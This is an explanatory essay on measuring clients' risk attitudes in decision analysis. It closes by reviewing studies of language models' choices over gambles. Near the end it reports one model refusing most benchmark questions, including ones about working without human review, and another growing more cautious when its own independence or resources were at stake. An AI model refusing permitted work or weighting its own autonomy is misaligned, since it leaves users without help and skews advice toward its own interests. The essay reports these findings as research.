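The analyst first frames the choice by settling what the options are, what the owner can decide later and which consequences count. If nobody lists a good option, such as a share with a guaranteed minimum, the later calculations will leave it out. The analyst then needs probabilities, and an engineer who has done many such jobs puts the chance of success at 50%. Next, the analyst values the outcomes, here by profit, and adds a dollar figure for anything else the owner cares about, such as the customer's goodwill.

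The fourth step is to work out what a risk-neutral client should do. The share is worth 0.5 × $40,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $15,000 on average, which is $3,000 more than the fee. The analyst then asks whether any risk attitude the owner might plausibly have would change the ranking. If none would, the analyst can recommend the share without measuring the owner's attitude.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996) observe in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that the probabilities in such an analysis often come from experts and the utilities from clients. The engineer knows how often these jobs succeed, and the owner knows what a $10,000 loss would mean.

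If the engineer says 40% instead of 50% to be on the safe side, the average value of the share falls to $10,000, and the fee looks better even to a risk-neutral owner. An owner who doesn't know about this caution can't undo it, and a cautious owner would add more. Keeping the probability separate from the owner's risk attitude also lets the analyst check the engineer's 50% against past jobs and revise it without asking the owner anything new.

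### Risk tolerance

For the last step, analysts usually give the client an exponential utility function:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R)

Here x is the gain or loss and R is the client's risk tolerance, a sum of money. A larger R means a straighter curve and less caution. The client's certainty equivalent (CE) for a gamble is then

CE = −R × ln[Σ p_i × exp(−x_i/R)]

and for gambles that are small compared with R, this is close to

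CE ≈ mean − variance/(2R)

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The second term is the risk premium, which quadruples when the stakes double and halves when R doubles.

Both outcomes of the profit share lie $25,000 from the mean of $15,000, so the variance is 25,000², or 625 million.

| Risk tolerance R | CE by the approximation | Exact CE | Better than the $12,000 fee? |
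|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $8,750 | $8,990 | No |
| $200,000 | $13,440 | $13,440 | Yes |

The owner should switch from the fee to the share when R passes about $103,000.

The approximation is exact if the outcomes follow a normal distribution, but it can fail badly when the stakes are high. If the outcomes were ten times larger, the owner might gain $400,000 or lose $100,000. With R at $50,000, the approximation equates this gamble with a sure loss of $475,000, although the owner can't lose more than $100,000. The exact calculation gives a sure loss of about $65,000.

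Exponential utility also treats the client as equally cautious at every level of wealth, so the same R applies before and after an inheritance. Most people can bear more risk when they are richer, so an analyst who uses this formula has to reassess R whenever the client's circumstances change much.

### One question for finding R

Analysts often estimate R with a single question. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* gives a version by Bob Clemen, the author of a textbook on decision analysis. The client imagines an even chance of winning X or losing X/2, and names the largest X at which they would just be willing to take the gamble. That X is roughly their risk tolerance. With exponential utility, the exact condition is

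½ exp(−X/R) + ½ exp(X/(2R)) = 1

which gives X = 0.96R. The difference of 4% hardly matters, since few people could answer that precisely.

The analyst doesn't need the owner's exact answer either, only whether X is above or below about $99,000, the value that corresponds to the switch at $103,000. If the owner would accept an even chance of winning $99,000 or losing $49,500, the analyst should recommend the share, and otherwise the fee. Because the question is about large sums, it also avoids the absurd results that Rabin derived from small bets.

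The analyst needs a range of plausible risk tolerances to know whether the question is worth asking. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites a survey of people aged 51 to 61 that used imaginary gambles over income. The median risk tolerance was 14% of a person's wealth, and the middle 80% ranged from 4% to 53%. If the owner has $600,000, that range is $24,000 to $318,000. The switching point of $103,000 is well inside it, so the analyst has to ask.

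Suppose the customer withdraws the fixed fee, so the owner must either take the share or turn the job down. Turning it down is better only if R is below about $15,200. Hardly anyone with $600,000 is that cautious, so the analyst can recommend the share immediately.

The second situation seems to be much more common in business. Smith reports that Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, found that risk attitude was a real practical concern in only 5–10% of business analyses. That figure reflects one consultant's experience, mostly with large companies. Patients facing surgery and families investing their savings risk far more of what they have, so analysts can less often ignore their risk attitude.

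### Other ways to ask

A single number can't describe the risk attitude of a client whose caution changes with wealth. The analyst needs several answers from the client to draw a utility curve, and there are four common ways to get them.

The most direct way to measure risk attitude is to ask for certainty equivalents. The analyst sets the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $100,000 at 1, then asks what sure sum the client would find as good as an even chance of either. If the client says $35,000, that sum has a utility of 0.5. The client then gives the sure sum equivalent to an even chance of $0 or $35,000, which has a utility of 0.25. Further questions fill in the client's utility curve. Each question builds on earlier answers, so an early mistake carries through to the rest.

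With probability equivalents, the analyst fixes the sure sum and varies the odds. A client who considers $35,000 as good as a 50% chance of $100,000 has again given $35,000 a utility of 0.5. If the client follows expected utility theory and makes no errors, the two methods must produce the same curve.

A price list turns the first method into a table of choices. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure sum, which rises from row to row. If the engineering firm's owner prefers the profit share to a sure $8,000 but would take a sure $9,000 instead of the share, the certainty equivalent is between those two sums, and R is between about $42,000 and $50,000. People may find choosing easier than naming a sum. But the table only narrows the certainty equivalent to a range between two rows, and some people switch back and forth between the gamble and the sure sum as they go down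 the table, which leaves the analyst with no clear answer.

All three methods assume that the client takes the stated probabilities at face value. Wakker and Deneffe designed the tradeoff method to avoid this. The analyst offers the owner two imaginary bets on whether the job succeeds:

- Bet 1 pays $10,000 if the job succeeds and $5,000 if it fails.
- Bet 2 pays $1,000 if the job fails and some larger sum if it succeeds.

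The owner names the larger sum that makes the bets equally good, say $16,000. The analyst then raises the first payment in Bet 1 from $10,000 to $16,000 and asks again. Suppose the owner now says $24,000. If q is the weight that the owner gives to success, the two answers mean that

q × [u($16,000) − u($10,000)] = (1 − q) × [u($5,000) − u($1,000)]

q × [u($24,000) − u($16,000)] = (1 − q) × [u($5,000) − u($1,000)]

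The right-hand sides are the same, so going from $10,000 to $16,000 adds as much utility as going from $16,000 to $24,000. The weight q cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know how likely the owner thinks success is, or whether the owner distorts that probability, as long as q stays the same across questions.

The tradeoff method takes more questions, and its bets are harder to compare. It also measures only how much the client values the outcomes, which may account for only part of their caution. Wakker and Deneffe found that people were more cautious about years of life than about money, although the method gave similarly shaped utility curves for both. The extra caution therefore had to come from something else, such as the weight people put on probabilities. An advisor who used only the curve would not account for it.

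### When the methods disagree

Hershey and Schoemaker compared the first two methods in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They asked the same people for a certainty equivalent and later for a related probability equivalent, or the reverse. The answers should have matched, but the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities.

The effect can be large enough to change a recommendation. Suppose the engineering firm's owner considers a sure $30,000 as good as a 60% chance of $100,000. Asked later what sure sum is as good as a 60% chance of $100,000, the owner should say $30,000, but says $50,000. These numbers are made up, but the error is usually in this direction. The first answer implies an R of about $36,000, and the second about $123,000. An analyst who asked only the first question would recommend the fixed fee, and one who asked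 only the second would recommend the share.

Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, gives the standard explanation for this. When the sure sum is fixed, people treat it as something they already have, so they see the gamble as risking a loss. They demand better odds because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. When they have to name the sure sum themselves, they don't yet think of it as theirs, and they see all the prizes as gains. Sugden imagines a prize-winner who may take either €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The winner can think of both sums as gains, or can think of being €100 richer already and risking that to gain €150 more. Sugden thinks it makes no sense to ask which view is correct.

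*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five methods of measuring utility by asking the same 65 economics students about years of life in good and poor health, in sessions at least a week apart. In three of the methods, the students compared a gamble with a sure outcome, and in the other two they compared two gambles. The answers to the first three violated expected utility theory, and prospect theory explained them better. The researchers found no violations in the comparisons between two gambles.

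That suggests a simple remedy, which is to avoid offering the client a sure thing. McCord and de Neufville proposed this in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), after finding that utility curves based on certainty equivalents depended on which probability the analyst used. *Equal Tails* (2015) proposes another remedy, giving all the options in a question the same range of outcomes. But a method that never mentions certainty can't detect whether clients care about it. They may have good reasons to, and their real choices often include a sure option, like the fixed fee.

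### Correcting the answers

An analyst could also ask the usual questions and correct the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a way to do this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). The analyst uses prospect theory to separate three things in the client's answers: the utility of the outcomes, loss aversion, and the distortion of probabilities. The analyst then keeps the utilities, discards the other two as biases, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

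Take the owner's first answer, and let u be the utility of the sure $30,000, with $0 at 0 and $100,000 at 1. If the owner treats the $30,000 as already in hand, winning the gamble is a gain of 1 − u and losing it is a loss of u. The two options are equally good when

w⁺(0.6) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.4) × u

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median numbers, the weights are 0.47 and 0.39, and u comes out at 0.35. In the owner's second answer, everything is a gain, so the utility of $50,000 is simply w⁺(0.6), or 0.47.

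| Owner's answer | Uncorrected utility of the sure sum | Corrected utility | Utility if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 is as good as a 60% chance of $100,000 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A 60% chance of $100,000 is as good as $50,000 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The uncorrected answers contradict each other, because $30,000 and $50,000 can't have the same utility for someone who wants more money. The correction removes this contradiction. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, it also removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

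But the correction has also removed nearly all of the owner's caution. Both answers were cautious, since a 60% chance of $100,000 is worth $60,000 on average and the owner would have settled for much less. The corrected utilities are close to those of a risk-neutral person, so the analyst would now recommend the profit share.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, objects that correcting a client's answers in this way overrides the client. In Thoma's example, Cookie Monster values every cookie equally but would rather have 47 cookies for certain than an even chance of 0 or 100. His cousin values cookies the same way and prefers the gamble. Thoma considers both choices rational, and both can be consistent with expected utility theory. Correcting Cookie Monster's answers would still give him the gamble, because the method assumes that he was trying to be risk-neutral and failed. The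 same correction would give Treatment 2 to the cautious patient who wanted Treatment 1.

Thoma also doubts that an analyst can tell from choices alone what to discard. Two clients might make identical choices, one because the word "loss" misled them and the other because avoiding a loss matters to them. Correcting their choices might help the first client, but it ignores something the second cares about.

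Her alternative is to change as little as possible by using the version of expected utility theory that best fits the client's actual choices. For the engineering firm's owner, R would then be somewhere between $36,000 and $123,000. This preserves the owner's caution, including any that came only from how the questions were worded. An analyst who had asked only for probability equivalents would build an exaggerated fear of loss into all later advice.

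The dispute matters less when the analyst can talk to the client. Bleichrodt and colleagues offer their correction for cases where the analyst can't hold interactive sessions, and according to Sugden they blame the inconsistencies on the questions rather than on clients' irrationality. Their main examples come from public health care, where officials must set priorities using surveys of people they will never meet. Sugden argues that such officials need a consistent measure of welfare and can use the correction to construct one without claiming to have found anyone's true preferences.

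An advisor with a single client can do better by showing the owner both answers, explaining that they conflict, and asking which one the owner would stand by. If the owner settles on $30,000, the fixed fee is the right recommendation, even if a theorist would find that much caution odd.

### Whose risk tolerance a company should use

In a large company, a manager usually answers the questions, though most of the money belongs to other people. Howard still questioned senior executives when he assessed three oil and chemical companies in the mid-1970s, and he arrived at risk tolerances of $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion. Each was about one-sixth of the company's equity at book value, the value of the shareholders' stake in the accounts. Two of his associates, McNamee and Celona, suggested using one-fifth of the company's stock-market value instead.

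Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, points out that these rules agreed only because the companies' shares were then trading below book value. By 2005, ExxonMobil's market value was more than three times its book value, so setting R at one-fifth of market value gave $70.4 billion, while setting it at one-sixth of book value gave $18.5 billion. A third rule, meant for a company's exploration unit, sets R at a quarter of the annual exploration budget, which gave only $241 million.

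Smith argues that all these figures are too low for a company with diversified shareholders. Consider an investor with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company. This investor bears one-millionth of every gain and loss, so a $1 billion loss costs them $1,000. To match the investor's preferences, the company should act as if its risk tolerance were a million times theirs, or $100 billion. In general,

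company's R / company's value = (investor's R / investor's wealth) / (share of wealth invested in the company)

A quite cautious investor might have a risk tolerance, R, of one-tenth of their wealth. If they also had as much as 10% of their wealth in one company, they would want that company's risk tolerance to equal its full value. Smith regards that as a minimum, and concludes that large companies should be close to risk-neutral about all but their largest gambles. The argument applies only to risks unrelated to the rest of the economy. A recession hits all of an investor's shares at once, so owning a little of each company gives much less protection against it.

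The formula yields one-sixth for someone whose R is one-sixth of their wealth and who has all of that wealth in the company. Some managers fit this description. Smith suspects that managers also judge each project in isolation and give losses too much weight, even when they are trying to serve the shareholders. He thinks directors and executives should set aside their personal exposure because they owe shareholders a duty of loyalty under American law.

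The dispute matters less for most decisions than one might expect from the range of numbers. The table applies each rule to a gamble in which ExxonMobil is equally likely to gain $4 billion or lose $1 billion, for an average gain of $1.5 billion.

| Rule | R | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the exploration budget | $0.24 billion | −$0.83 billion |
| One-sixth of book equity | $18.5 billion | $1.33 billion |
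| One-fifth of market value | $70.4 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Full market value (Smith's minimum) | $352 billion | $1.49 billion |

The company should take the gamble under the last three rules and refuse it only under the exploration-unit rule. This shows the danger of letting each department apply its own risk tolerance. A unit that treats a billion-dollar loss as a catastrophe will turn down projects that nearly all the shareholders would want.

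Bickel accepts that diversified shareholders should be neutral about such risks, but asks whether a company might still have reasons to be cautious. He considers three costs that analysts usually leave out of their models.

One reason for a company to be cautious is financial distress. A company close to bankruptcy loses customers, suppliers and staff, so a gamble that brings it closer costs more than the money at stake. Under Bickel's main assumptions, this justifies a risk tolerance (R) of 5.6 times the company's value, which is hardly cautious. Even for a weak company with unusually high distress costs, R is four times its value. Another reason is the cost of raising money from outside when a bad year leaves the company short of cash for good projects. This also produces risk tolerances well above one-fifth of market value, even on extreme assumptions.

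The third cost gives Howard's rules some support. Shareholders can't watch everything a chief executive does, so they tie the executive's pay to the company's results. This exposes the executive to the company's risks, and a cautious executive will want higher pay in return. Riskier projects therefore cost the shareholders more, even if the shareholders themselves don't mind the risk. In Bickel's model,

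company's R = executive's R / executive's share of each dollar gained or lost

One study of 1,688 American chief executives found that the typical one gained or lost $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders did. If such an executive has an R of $10 million, the company's R should be about $3.1 billion, roughly one-fifth of the value of a $15 billion company. When Bickel applied the model to actual oil, drug and chemical companies, R was one-fifth of market value or less for some and around five times market value for others. He concludes that one-fifth is probably at the low end of what the model can justify, and that one-sixth of book value has little support. The estimates depend heavily on how cautious executives are and how much of their wealth is in company shares, and neither is well known.

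Smith could reply that executives ought to ignore their own exposure. Bickel answers that people respond to incentives, and that shareholders do better to allow for this than to wish it were not so. That seems right about executive pay, but it doesn't make the executive's own R the correct one for the company. An advisor who asks a manager for the largest acceptable X should therefore specify whose money would be at risk.

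Bickel views a low corporate R as a shortcut to account for costs missing from the model. An analyst who has already included the cost of possible bankruptcy in the outcomes should not also lower R to reflect it, because that would count the same cost twice.

Unlike these managers, the owner of the engineering firm is the only shareholder, and most of the owner's wealth may be in the business. If so, Smith's formula gives the firm nearly the same risk tolerance as its owner, so his argument gives no reason to recommend the profit share to an owner who would rather have the fee.

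## What models choose when the odds are given

A decision analyst learns how cautious a client is by offering gambles with known odds, and researchers can do the same with a language model. The prompt states every probability, so a cautious choice can't come from an exaggerated estimate of the danger. The model's choices therefore reflect its attitude to risk when nobody has told it which attitude to use.

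### From a list of choices to a certainty equivalent

The research organization Rethink Priorities published a benchmark of this kind in November 2026. In its simplest task, Mikaelson and colleagues let a model choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, and a sure number of tokens, which are points in a game. The sure number ran from 5 to 15, and the model faced each of these eleven choices 50 times. In the main tests, each choice was a separate question, so the model couldn't see the others. The researchers also varied which option came first, to cancel out any effect of position on the model's choices.

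They then fitted a curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount x:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

The certainty equivalent is the value of x at which this share is 50%, which is −a/b. For example, a model that always refuses 7 tokens, takes 8 half the time and always takes 9 has a certainty equivalent of 8. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so the model's risk premium is 2 tokens, or 20%. (A positive premium again means caution. Some of the benchmark's charts use the opposite sign.)

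A risk-neutral model should refuse a sure 9 and accept a sure 11. At 10 the options are equally good, and most of the models take the sure amount. Their answers therefore switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses the halfway point at about 9.5, which is the usual result for risk neutrality in this test. A risk-neutral model that chose the gamble at 10 would score 10.5 instead.

The one-token steps are also too coarse to detect mild caution. Someone who would sell the gamble for 9.1 tokens gives the same eleven answers as someone who would sell it for 9.9. A reading of 9.5 therefore rules out a premium much above 10%, but not one of 5%.

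### Why newer models are steadier

OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards valuing gambles at their expected value. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions moved less steadily, and GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of the expected value.

The models also became less sensitive to how the researchers asked. For four current models, Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote the question in dozens of ways, including archaic English and the style of a detective story. They also added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that it was Tuesday. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, no change of wording, order or answer format moved the certainty equivalent by as much as 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was much less steady. Its certainty equivalent moved by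 0.95 tokens when the two options swapped places, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together or separately. (One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but the figures are spreads, so a larger number means less stability.)

One explanation for both trends is that newer models calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. The calculation gives the same result in any style of English, and one option has the higher value at every offer except 10. The older GPT models partly fit this explanation, since they came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the choices at once.

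The older models could do the arithmetic too. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the models, old and new, had worked out an expected value in at least 93% of these cases and rarely got it wrong. The older ones more often set it aside because of the details of the situation. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share in which the model never engaged with the situation in its reasoning rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choice, but here it matches the choices. Across 21 situations, the story noticeably changed GPT-4o's certainty equivalent in 10 and GPT-5.6's in one.

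A model can also choose consistently without being risk-neutral. In some stories the worse outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these stories stayed equally cautious however the researchers reworded the stories. Their choices varied more when the worse outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, with no indication of how much that mattered. Consistency seems to come from having one clear rule to apply, whether that rule is "maximize the average" or "never let the bank fail".

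### Caution grows with the stakes

Each of the benchmark's gambles over money had even odds of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The sure amounts were spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart, so this test can detect much milder caution than the one with tokens. The prompt stated the expected value, so no model needed to calculate it.

Two older or smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level. The four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. For comparison, the last row of the table describes a person with $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable.

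| Chooser | Premium when the average is $10 | Premium when the average is $10 million | Sure sum as good as $5 million or $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Person with $100,000 | 0% | 13% | $8.7 million |

Growing caution isn't a defect in itself, because $15 million is not three times as useful as $5 million to most people. At the highest stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol is bolder than the person in the last row, and Sonnet 5 is more cautious. Three of these models are oddly cautious even over $10. Sonnet 5 would take a sure $9 over an even chance of $5 or $15, which the declining usefulness of extra money can't explain.

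No premium in the table is right for every client, because the prompt doesn't specify whose money is at stake. A large company with diversified shareholders should be almost risk-neutral about $10 million, but a family should not. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a risk-neutral fund manager who first tests a model on $1,000 and is satisfied might then find it too risk-averse with the whole portfolio.

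### Choosing for oneself and for a person

In another test with tokens, the model chose for itself, for a human or for another AI model. When it chose for someone else, it was prompted to estimate what that person or model would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
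| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, by a margin too large to be chance. Llama's shift may mean little, because a model could move from 10.44 to 9.58 just by changing what it does when the options are equal. The shifts for Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are much larger than that. When choosing for a person, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 accepted about 8 guaranteed tokens, giving up a fifth of the gamble's average payoff.

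That is a good guess about people. By Tversky and Kahneman's median numbers, an even chance of 20 is worth about 7.5. GPT-5.6 Sol guesses badly by this standard. It may give identical answers because it predicts that people are risk-neutral, or because it calculates the average without taking the person into account. The benchmark can't distinguish these causes, but an advisor with either approach would recommend too much risk for a typical client who had said nothing about risk.

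The researchers then told the models that each token was worth $10 to the person. Gemini 3.8 Flash became 0.67 tokens more cautious, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Sonnet 5 became more cautious by smaller amounts. Opus 5, which was already cautious for people, hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change at all.

Several models also became more cautious when their own tokens had consequences for them, such as extra computing power. These results are more useful for predicting how an AI agent might act on its own behalf than for judging its advice.

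### Choices with a story attached

The last part of the benchmark replaced the bare numbers with 13 realistic decisions. Six of these affected people, for example which crop to plant in a drought or which treatment to recommend for a disease. The other seven concerned the AI itself, for example how many decisions it could make without human review.

Premiums are hard to compare across stories because the range of outcomes, relative to the average, differs. In a story about school tests, the average score was 70 and the gamble led to 58 or 82, so a chooser who cared only about the worst case would show a premium of 12 points, or 17% of the average. In a story about a pension fund, the same caution would give 71%. The researchers therefore rescaled each certainty equivalent so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, which makes 0.5 neutral in every story.

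On this scale, most of the newest models made almost the same choices whether the odds came in a story or as numbers alone. Opus 5 was the main exception, becoming more cautious in nine of the 13 stories, especially when its own independence or resources were at stake. Only the pension fund story made a clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In that story, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a safe fund with a known return and a risky one with even odds of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The benchmark counts a model as risk-neutral if it switches to the safe fund when that fund's return reaches 7%, the average of 12% and 2%. But pensions are paid from the final sum, and returns compound. After ten years, each dollar in the risky fund has become either $3.11 or $1.22, or $2.16 on average, and the safe fund would have to return 8% a year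 to match that average. A manager who switches at 7% is therefore risk-averse about the final sum, though neutral about the annual return. Logarithmic utility over the final sum gives nearly the same switching point, 6.9%.

Opus 5's reasoning led to opposite choices in two answers where the safe fund returned 5%. In one, it chose the safe fund because a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. In the other, it discussed risk carefully but made a serious mistake. It chose the risky fund, arguing that even an extremely cautious investor, with a relative risk aversion of 10 (0 is neutral and 1 is logarithmic utility), would value it at a sure 5.9% a year. But 5.9% is the value for a gamble that lasts one year. When the same return repeats for ten years, this investor would value the risky fund at only about 2.8% a year and should clearly choose the safe one.

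Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the main analysis because it refused so often. It refused every time when the tokens were its own, and 69% of the time when they were a person's. In the story about working without human review, it refused 89% of the time if the prompt described the gamble first, but 1% of the time if the sure option came first. Since the decision was the same in both versions, the refusals look like a reaction to wording and are not evidence of caution about risk. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions.

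### Twelve models choose a portfolio

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all 12 models they tested were cautious. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models, and none used extended reasoning. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. The model had to answer immediately with a single letter, A or B.

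For the open models, the researchers could read the internal scores that determine how likely each letter is. For the others, they mostly asked the same question many times and counted the answers. They then fitted this formula for the value of a portfolio with an expected return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ percent:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The number β measures caution, and a risk-neutral model would have a β of zero. A second number, κ, measures how strongly the model responds to differences in value:

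P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V_A − V_B)))

All 12 estimates of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose an investor holds a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and considers one with a standard deviation of 30%. By these estimates, Qwen would recommend switching if the riskier portfolio returned more than 7.5%. The threshold would be about 9% for Sonnet 4.6, about 11% for GPT-4o and 17% for Ministral. Clients who asked different models the same question could therefore end up with very different investments.

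Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences, and in one respect they were. All the models favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and less risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent most often, in about one in seven of its chains of three comparisons.

The models did less well at ignoring the order of the options. If A and B are the same portfolio, a model should choose each letter half the time, but most of the models strongly favoured one. This matters when the portfolios are different but almost equally attractive, because their order can then decide the recommendation. When the portfolios swapped places, the seven open models still chose the same position in 42% of comparisons designed to be close and in 14% of other trade-offs between risk and return. They never did so when one portfolio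 was better on both.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should also not affect the choice between those two, but it often changed the odds of a model choosing one over the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

Llama's high score isn't much of a recommendation, because its choices were close to random and its preferences were too weak to be distorted much. Its κ was so low that it would choose a portfolio worth five percentage points more than the alternative only 55% of the time.

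The estimates of caution also depend on wording. When the researchers put the same numbers in a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is nearly neutral. This undermines the ranking of models by caution more than it undermines the general finding, since every estimate stayed above zero.

### How both results can be true

The benchmark found recent models close to neutral, while the portfolio study found every model cautious. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models under different conditions. Most of the models in the portfolio study were older or smaller, and all had to answer without working anything out. That restriction may have made them more cautious, since the older GPT models in the benchmark were more cautious when they had to answer directly.

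Not reasoning before they chose can't be the whole explanation for the small models' risk aversion. When Buchanan and Foster let four of them reason first, two became less cautious and two became more cautious, but all four remained risk-averse.

The tasks also have different stakes. Twenty tokens are worth almost nothing, while an annual portfolio could be most of what someone owns. A person with logarithmic utility and all their wealth in the portfolio would have a β of about 0.005, near the middle of the 12 estimates, but would be almost perfectly risk-neutral about $10. The same ordinary attitude to risk could therefore produce both near-neutrality in the first test and caution in the second.

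The wording of the task may push in the same direction. Giving a standard deviation in the prompt suggests that it should be used, and the text that models learn from is full of advice to weigh return against risk. The benchmark's pension story is consistent with this, since it was the only story that made otherwise neutral models cautious. A model's choices over tokens are therefore a poor guide to how it will advise on investments, and it needs to be tested on investments directly.

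### Whether safety training makes models cautious

One theory is that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also makes them avoid risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested this theory in two stages. In the first, 50 models completed five tasks, ranging from rating their own willingness to take risks to dividing money between shares and bonds. Some models invested everything, while others invested nothing. Models that ranked higher on a public safety leaderboard tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. In two of the tasks, the safety ranking accounted for only 8–9% of the variation in the risk ranking.

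In the second stage, five models were each trained on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The training had the largest effect on Mistral 7B, a small model that had received little safety training. In one task, a model has $10 and may bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the amount it bets and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet the full $10. Mistral bet an average of $5.65 before the training and $1.05 after it. With $100 to bet, its average fell from $58.75 to $0.

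Ouyang and colleagues estimate that, across the five models, a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. They describe this as a causal effect. There is good evidence that the training changed the models' choices, because the researchers compared each model with itself and changed only the training. The evidence is much weaker on which aspect of the training caused the change.

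Any extra training on a narrow set of examples can disturb a small model, whatever the examples are about, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ethical content from that of the extra training. Separating them would require training the same model on the same amount of unrelated text and measuring its risk-taking again. The researchers did train separate versions of Mistral on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and each version described itself as risk-averse every time. They note that the helpfulness and honesty examples don't contain the word "risk", which rules out one trivial explanation. But since three different kinds of text had such similar effects, the cause may be something they share, such as the extra training itself.

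Other results suggest that the training changed more than Mistral's attitude to risk. Its score on a sentiment analysis test dropped from 70% to 17%, though its score on an IQ test hardly changed. It also stopped responding to instructions about risk. Before the training, it bet $8.16 of the $10 when told to love risk and $1.78 when told to avoid it. After the training, it bet nothing in either case. The researchers see this as caution that prompts can't override, but the model could equally be giving one stock answer.

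The measure of ethics has a similar weakness. Each question has two possible answers, and Mistral began with about 50% right, the score expected from guessing. Its later score of nearly 100% could partly reflect learning how the test works. GPT-4o started above 90%, so training had little room to improve its score. Each model answered the risk questions hundreds of times, but there were only five models, so the estimate of 2% to 8% is less certain than the number of answers suggests.

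The newer benchmark's results don't fit a simple rule that more safety training makes models more cautious. Developers have trained all the leading models to avoid harm, yet GPT-5.6 Sol is close to risk-neutral over tokens while Opus 5 is cautious. It's still plausible that some kinds of safety training increase caution. A developer who retrains a model for safety should recheck its attitude to risk, even if the cause of any change is unclear, because a change would give clients different advice without their knowing why.

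### A consistent attitude and a suitable one

GPT-5.6 Sol's choices over tokens are almost perfectly consistent, but this is of limited use to a cautious client who values the 20-token gamble at 7.5 tokens. The client and the model agree on nine of the eleven choices in the price list, or 82%. Both choose the gamble when the sure amount is 7 or less and the sure amount when it is 10 or more. At 8 and 9, the client prefers the sure amount, but the model recommends the gamble regardless of the style of English or the order used. The 82% agreement rate overstates the model's value to this client, who hardly needed an advisor for the nine easy choices.

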